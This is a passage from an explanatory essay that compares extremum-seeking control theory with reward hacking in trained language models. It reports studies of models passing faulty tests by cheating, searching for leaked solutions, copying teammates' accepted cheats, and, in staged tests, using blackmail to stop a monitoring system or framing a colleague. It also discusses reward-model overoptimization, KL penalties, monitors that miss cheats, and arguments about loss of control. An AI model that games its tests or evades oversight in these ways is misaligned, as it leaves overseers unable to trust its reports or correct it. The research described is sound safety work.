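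In the 2025 analysis of markets with many firms, a firm with a more popular product is a stronger deceiver because its price has more effect on the other firms' sales. The loop is guaranteed to be stable if δ is below 1, and the resting point is a Nash equilibrium of the altered game if δ is below 2 and that game has a single resting point. With several deceivers, these limits apply to the length of the vector of their δs. Neither condition is necessary. In the paper's three-firm simulation, one firm reached its target profit with a δ of about 2.5 by pushing up one competitor's price.

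Random dithers are harder for a deceiver to learn, but *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (2025) shows that deception still works if the deceiver can measure the victim's dither as it happens.

Some games are immune. The altered slope is ∂P₁/∂x₁ + δ·∂P₁/∂x₂, so deception leaves the victim's best choices where they were if both of these slopes are zero in exactly the same places. Tang and colleagues (2024) give an example in which player 1 minimizes a cost whose slopes are

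- 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 with respect to its own action, and
- x₁ + x₂/3 + 7/3 with respect to its rival's.

The slope with respect to the rival's action is exactly a third of the slope with respect to player 1's own action, so copying the dither multiplies player 1's slope estimate by 1 + δ/3. As with the corrupted estimates of 2021, the estimate is still zero where the true slope is zero. Changing the 7/3 to 4/3 leaves the honest equilibrium unchanged but removes this immunity. Such exact proportions are rare, and no choice of costs, demand or buyers' preferences makes the two price-setting firms immune.

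A player is also safe if its payoff doesn't depend on the rival's action at all.

### Large harmless errors and small harmful ones

In all these cases, the damage depends on whether the error changes with the seeker's own probing, and whether that change adds to the slope or only rescales it. The size of the error is a poor predictor of the damage. A constant error of 100 has no effect, and a controller that loses 90% of its messages still finds the optimum if it handles the losses properly, but a price ripple of 0.04 sends a firm far from its optimum.

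The same arithmetic applies to an agent that learns from marks. Suppose that a language model answers half of its questions in a plain style and half in a confident one, and that plain answers are right 60% of the time and confident ones 55%. Two graders might mark them like this:

| Grader | Share of all marks that are wrong | Plain answers passed | Confident answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 30% of marks wrong, at random | 30% | 54% | 52% |
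| Passes 15% of the wrong answers that sound confident, and makes no other mistakes | 3.4% | 60% | 61.75% |

The careless grader still pushes the model towards the plain style, but more slowly, because its random mistakes multiply the measured difference between the styles by 1 − 2s, the factor from the 2021 calculation. The careful grader pushes the model towards the worse style, but anyone choosing by overall accuracy would pick it because it makes about a ninth as many mistakes.

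Missing marks cause the same kind of trouble as missing commands. Suppose short answers deserve an average of 60 points and long answers 70, but the grading program times out on 5% of short answers and 30% of long ones. If the training system records a timeout as zero, the averages become 57 and 49, and the agent learns to write short answers. Filling each gap with the average of the marks received, about 64, gives 60.2 and 68.3. This corresponds to holding the last value, and it likewise keeps the signal pointing in the right direction but weakens it somewhat.

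### When the agent influences its own evaluator

In the control studies, the error is caused by an attacker or rival who has learned the dither. An agent that influences its own evaluator causes the error itself. If the same grader gives a more flattering answer a higher mark, the extra marks rise and fall with the agent's random variation, so training includes them in the estimated slope. This can happen without the agent planning to influence anyone.

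The comparison holds up to this point, because a policy-gradient method also multiplies the score by the agent's own deviation. It also explains why randomization isn't enough. Drug trials have the same problem. Random assignment prevents the healthier patients from all getting the drug, but if the doctors know who got it and rate those patients five points higher, a larger trial only makes the inflated result more precise. To avoid this, the trial has to hide from the doctors which patients got the drug.

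Secrecy protects an agent's trainer less than it protects a firm. A firm might be able to hide its random price changes from a rival until it has measured their effect. A grader has to read an answer to mark it, so it always sees the agent's deviation in real time, which is what the deceiver in the random version needs. A trainer can still hide features that should not matter, for instance by rewriting all answers in one neutral style before grading.

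For agents, the bias mostly doesn't grow as 1/a. When the agent's own behaviour causes the error, a smaller variation in behaviour also causes a smaller variation in the error, as in the row for θ in the first table. The exception is an evaluator whose score jumps at a threshold, such as one that gives a fixed bonus B to every answer above a certain length. If the agent's behaviour is centred on the threshold and varies with a sinusoidal dither of amplitude a, the bonus adds 2B/(πa) to the estimated slope, by the same calculation as for the blocked commands, so a smaller dither makes the estimate larger.

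The remedy for lost messages only partly applies to training an agent. Teixeira and colleagues assume that the network confirms each delivery, so the system knows which values are missing and can replace them. A trainer can likewise see when a timeout occurs. But a mark inflated by flattery arrives on time and looks like any other, so the trainer doesn't know which marks to replace.

The comparison is weakest for an agent that has a model of its evaluator. An extremum seeker can exploit a measurement error only if its dither encounters the error, and then only by following the local slope. An agent that can predict how a grader will react could go straight to an answer it has never tried, and none of these results limits how far it could move in one step.

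## 2022 to 2026: AI agents trained on a measured reward

Researchers can track the intended target while an AI system optimizes a proxy for it, as long as they choose the target themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) did this with language models from the GPT-3 family. Those models are now old, but the experiment is still the clearest measurement of the rise and fall in the target that the parabolas predict.

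### A true score that the experimenters own

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model to raise its score from a small reward model (J) and tracked its score from the large one (T).

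Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the trainer changes the model's weights to raise that score. For both methods, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the model had moved from its starting point. This is the average of log(p_new/p_old) over the new model's answers, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give an answer. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9.

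With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in the true score:

Best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gain under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain under reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at 2.72 times that distance. Going 50% past the peak loses 25% of the maximum gain under best-of-n and 11% under reinforcement learning, so stopping slightly late loses little.

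Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then fit the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, which makes the true score peak higher and at a greater distance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain these curves by itself, because if noise were the only problem, the true score would normally keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the curves to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

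Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in judged quality.

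Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. Their experiment also does not account for any difference between the labels and what people want.

### Flaws that training finds

Programming tasks are a common source of reward because a computer can score the code by running tests, without a human judge. But a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem.

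Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with flaws of this kind. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. Training raised the cheating rate from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, but only slightly on another.

They also tried the same training on models that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These models also learned to cheat on the coding tasks, and rewarding them during the later training for following the rules did not reduce the cheating. But they cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks that looked nothing like the coding environments.

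Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a more extreme result when they trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, its cheating rate was nearly 100% by the end of training, after only 24 steps. For comparison, they trained models that did not cheat in an environment without the flaws.

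This supports the lesson that an error matters when it changes with the agent's own behaviour. In Jose and Stastny's environment, almost all of the reward's slope comes from that error. Correct code always fails the incorrect test, so the model's score depends on how often it cheats and not on how well it programs. Most real training sets contain many sound tests, which reward honest improvement as well, so these experiments show how quickly a model can learn to cheat, but not how often ordinary training teaches it to.

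Cheating is common in released models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts. Judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

Those figures depend on what the judges count as cheating. In one family of tasks, agents often read the answers to the test set, but the judges counted this as cheating only if the final solution relied on those answers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants flaws in 89 coding environments and automatically detects when an agent exploits them, which reduces the need for judgement.

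Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether frontier models look for answers even when none are available. Gui selected 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, removed every copy of the solutions and cut off the network. Nearly every model still searched for the solution, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. These searches were concentrated on the hardest problems.

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut from training environments that leaked the answers, and the training experiments make that plausible. But Gui observed the models only after training, and a capable model that is stuck might search its surroundings even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

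### Effects outside the rewarded task

Learning to cheat on coding tasks can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Jose and Stastny tested their models in conversations with an automated auditor and in two staged situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to get its own role expanded. Models that had learned to cheat had worse combined scores than models that had not.

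Stating in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of this. Models trained with the statement still learned to cheat, but their scores on the other tests were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. An earlier study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested, so the remedy may not work everywhere.

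Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection without changing the prompt. They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model expressed that view, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents.

The tests and rewards were the same with and without the permissive prompt, and the models ended up cheating about equally often, but the reason a model was given for its behaviour also affected what it learned. Extremum seeking has no counterpart to this effect, because in a control loop J, the starting point and the settings determine where the estimate ends up.

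### Cheating that passes between agents

Agents can also learn to cheat without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test and an explicit rule against cheating. It could submit correct code that failed the wrong test, report the test, or break the rule.

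When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

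Vaid points out that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. This may not hold for other Anthropic models or other tasks.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated. An extremum seeker moves away from a change that lowers its signal, but these agents had also learned from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test.

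Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on their first problem cheated on the next one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may arise because a problem that tempts many agents produces both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. Vaid got better evidence that exposure causes cheating from an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats shown in the record. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from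 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. Three rounds after the first exposure, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The models' weights stayed fixed throughout these experiments, so no agent was climbing a reward, and the results neither support nor contradict the theorems about climbing. The results would matter for training if a company later trained a model on work that the team had accepted. Vaid leaves open whether such training would make the cheating permanent.

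### When every attempt gets the same score

An extremum seeker can't detect a slope without a dither. A language model in training probes by giving different answers to the same prompt, but those answers can stop varying.

GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the spread of the scores. If every answer passes or every answer fails, the differences are zero and the group contributes nothing to training. For a group of eight independent attempts that each pass with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

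| Share of attempts that pass | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% |

Jose and Stastny observed the behavior described in the last row in practice. Once a model cheated successfully in nearly all of its attempts, training barely updated it. In the runs that began with the artificial documents, the model's misalignment score then stayed flat until training ended.

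The evidence supports the basic lesson about the dither, but the consequence is different. A control loop might stop before it reached the peak of J, whereas these models stopped because they had reached the highest score available.

The loss of variation could still cause trouble if the trainer repaired the tests. A model that tried the old cheat every time would fail every time, and the group would again provide no signal to lead the model back to honest work. This would resemble the vehicle that could not follow a moving source after its dither had vanished. Jose and Stastny did not test this. A trainer could avoid the problem by returning to an earlier copy of the model.

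Variation also helps a model discover cheats. If 3% of attempts cheat, about 22% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one cheat. A rare cheat can have a large effect as soon as it appears, because when one attempt cheats and the other seven fail, the cheat gets a normalized score of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38.

### Reward models that go out of date

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like those examples. For example, Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers were always better in the examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. They had seen trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

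The language model has moved to a region where J was always a poor measure of T. This looks like drift, but the reward model hasn't changed. The control formula for lag, v/(kh), doesn't apply here because it assumes a peak that moves while the controller follows it.

The usual remedy is still close to the engineers': take fresh measurements. The trainer collects new human judgements on the current model's answers and trains a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit with their formula. If k reward models in succession each cover an equal part of the total distance d, the true score becomes

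d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

With four reward models, the peak is four times as far away and four times as high. This assumes that each new reward model gives the same gains as the first, however good the language model has become. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they expected the formula to fail when there are too many reward models.

Real drift occurs when an agent changes what people want or do. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change its users' behaviour. Those suggestions then shift the system's objective, much as the shop's prices changed how its customers responded. Maier and colleagues consider research on such feedback too preliminary to build on, so the control results about moving optima remain untested for trained language models.

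### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Many trainers subtract a penalty from the reward proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. In the running example, a loop that starts at −2 and climbs J minus 0.25·(θ + 2)² stops exactly at the intended peak instead of at 0.5. But the penalty only limits how far the loop moves and doesn't affect its initial direction, so a loop that starts at 0.1, with the same penalty on its distance from there, still moves to 0.42.

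In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The true score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whether or not training included the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

The trainer of a language model can calculate how strong the penalty has to be. If the trainer maximizes the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model cheats in 3% of its attempts, and a cheat earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0.

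| Penalty strength λ | Share of cheats in the best penalized model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

A penalty of 1 would keep cheating rare. But it would keep an honest solution that the model finds in 3% of its attempts just as rare, and training is meant to make such solutions common. The penalty can favour honest work only if honest work was already more likely than cheating. A model that always cheats would have a KL divergence of only 3.5 from its starting point on this task, which is less than the divergence produced by choosing the best of 1,000 answers.

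### Random changes to the weights

Evolution strategies vary a model's weights directly, whereas most reward-based training of language models varies the answers and then calculates how to change the weights. This makes evolution strategies the current AI method most similar to extremum seeking. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

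At each step they make 30 copies of the model and add a different set of small random numbers, ε, to the weights of each copy. They score every copy and convert the scores to Z, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then update the weights θ by

θ ← θ + α·(average of Z·ε over the 30 copies),

where α sets the size of the step. Multiplying each score by the perturbation that produced it is demodulation, with random noise in place of the sine wave. Independent random numbers also remove the need to give every parameter its own frequency.

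Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough. With N random perturbations of n parameters, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about √(N/n), even if the scores contain no noise. For 30 copies and 7 billion parameters this is 0.000065, so the update moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the true gradient. The method can work only if most sideways movement hardly affects the reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest that relatively few directions may matter in a large language model.

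One experiment used evolution strategies and GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the shortest correct answer was "Red", any three characters earned the full reward. With no KL penalty or a weak one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never produced such strings, although they had no KL penalty and reached a similar reward.

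Qiu and colleagues suggest that random changes to the weights smooth the reward. A cheat that works only with very specific weights scores badly on average across the 30 copies. A large sinusoidal dither passed over the narrow false peak in the same way. They call their explanation a hypothesis and say it still lacks direct evidence.

The paper also mentions a simpler possibility. GRPO chooses each word partly at random, so it can happen to produce a meaningless symbol and receive a reward for it. In the paper's version of evolution strategies, each copy always gives its most likely answer, so the search may never have found the symbols.

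Neither explanation gives a reason to expect protection against a cheat that many different settings of the weights can produce. Smoothing did not help with the broad error in the pair of parabolas. Writing code that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer could well be such an error, but the experiment on short answers can't show whether it is. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) describes a long history of reward hacking in evolutionary methods. Researchers usually dealt with it by correcting the score and running the search again.

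The sideways movement can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on number puzzles and tracked its score on an unrelated test of common sense. With evolution strategies, the puzzle score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the common-sense score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the common-sense score stayed stable. By step 500, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

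*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a smaller difference, a factor of 41 to 44, across four models. The paper attributes part of the distance to accumulated movement in directions that have little effect on the reward. This movement may well affect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. If an ability is near a smooth peak, even random steps will lower it on average, for the same reason that dither causes hunting loss.

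Results differ on whether evolution strategies or GRPO changes a model's behaviour more. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) measured how much training on one task changed a model's answers on others, relative to the change on the trained task. That ratio was 2.34 times as high for evolution strategies as for GRPO. In Qiu and colleagues' test of short answers, however, evolution strategies changed the model's answers less than GRPO did at a similar reward. Results also differ on which method learns better. On the number puzzles with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues report 37.3% for evolution strategies against 14.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues report 53.0% against 56.4%.

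### Where the comparison breaks down

No published study appears to compare extremum seeking with reward hacking. The two closest papers combine extremum seeking with reinforcement learning to improve control, but neither is about a flawed reward. *Extremum-Seeking Action Selection for Accelerating Policy Optimization* (2024) adds sinusoidal probes to an agent's actions so that the agent learns from better examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation under Distribution Shift* (Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker, 2026) uses extremum seeking to help a trained robot cope with conditions that differ from those in its training.

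The number of parameters is one reason for caution about the comparison. A control engineer can often plot J for one or two inputs and see its peaks, but nobody can do that for billions of weights. The sideways drift in evolution strategies also barely exists with a single input.

Agents can also make large jumps, while an extremum seeker has to follow the slope. The models in Gui's tests could switch within one attempt from studying the code to searching the computer for a solution. Vaid's agents could adopt a complete method from a teammate without trying any of the steps in between. A small change in the weights can also produce jumps by making a very different answer slightly more likely. Individual actions can therefore change abruptly even when the average score changes smoothly.

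The most important difference is that a language model can use a description of how it will be scored. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents working alone read a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 out of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 out of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. The agents hadn't yet received any score for cheating. An extremum seeker can respond only to a signal it has measured, so theorems about demodulation don't cover an agent that responds to a description of the signal.

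### More reliable optimization, or less of it

*Extremum Seeking Control* describes extremum seeking and AI as complementary, because feedback theory can provide mathematical reliability that learned systems often lack. This is a reasonable hope for a robot like the one Saxena and colleagues studied. A controller with a few inputs can correct a learned policy while the robot runs, and it is small enough for engineers to prove things about its behavior. If the measured error in the robot's movement is what the owner wants to reduce, more reliable convergence is a clear benefit.

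When a model is trained on a flawed reward, a more reliable optimizer could do harm because it would more consistently find the behavior that maximizes that reward. Jose and Stastny's training already did so reliably, producing models that cheated nearly every time.

Maier and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. They argue that training never produces a model that exactly satisfies its objective, that no objective fully captures what its designers want, and that enough optimization can turn these gaps into serious failures. Because nobody can tell in advance when this will happen, and a capable agent may resist correction, they argue that optimizing without a limit risks an irreversible loss of control.

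The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is weaker, because a gap can exist without more optimization making the result worse. A constant error does no harm, and the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. Maier and colleagues reply that a developer who can't describe the gap mathematically can't know whether it is harmless.

Gao and colleagues could predict the peak in the true score for reward models of different sizes, which suggests that the peak is sometimes regular enough to forecast. But they needed the true score to fit their curves, which a developer with only the proxy doesn't have.

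A limit on optimization would also need a unit of measurement. KL divergence is a poor unit for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Distance in the weights is no better, since evolution strategies can move the weights dozens or hundreds of times as far as GRPO and reach similar accuracy. Counting training steps would not have helped with Jose and Stastny's models, which needed only 24 steps.

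A developer could instead let training continue only while regular checks show no decline in the model's behaviour. This avoids choosing a unit, but the checks have to keep working as the model changes. Khursheed and colleagues found that automated monitors caught a smaller share of cheats when models had first learned the written rules than they did with the original model.
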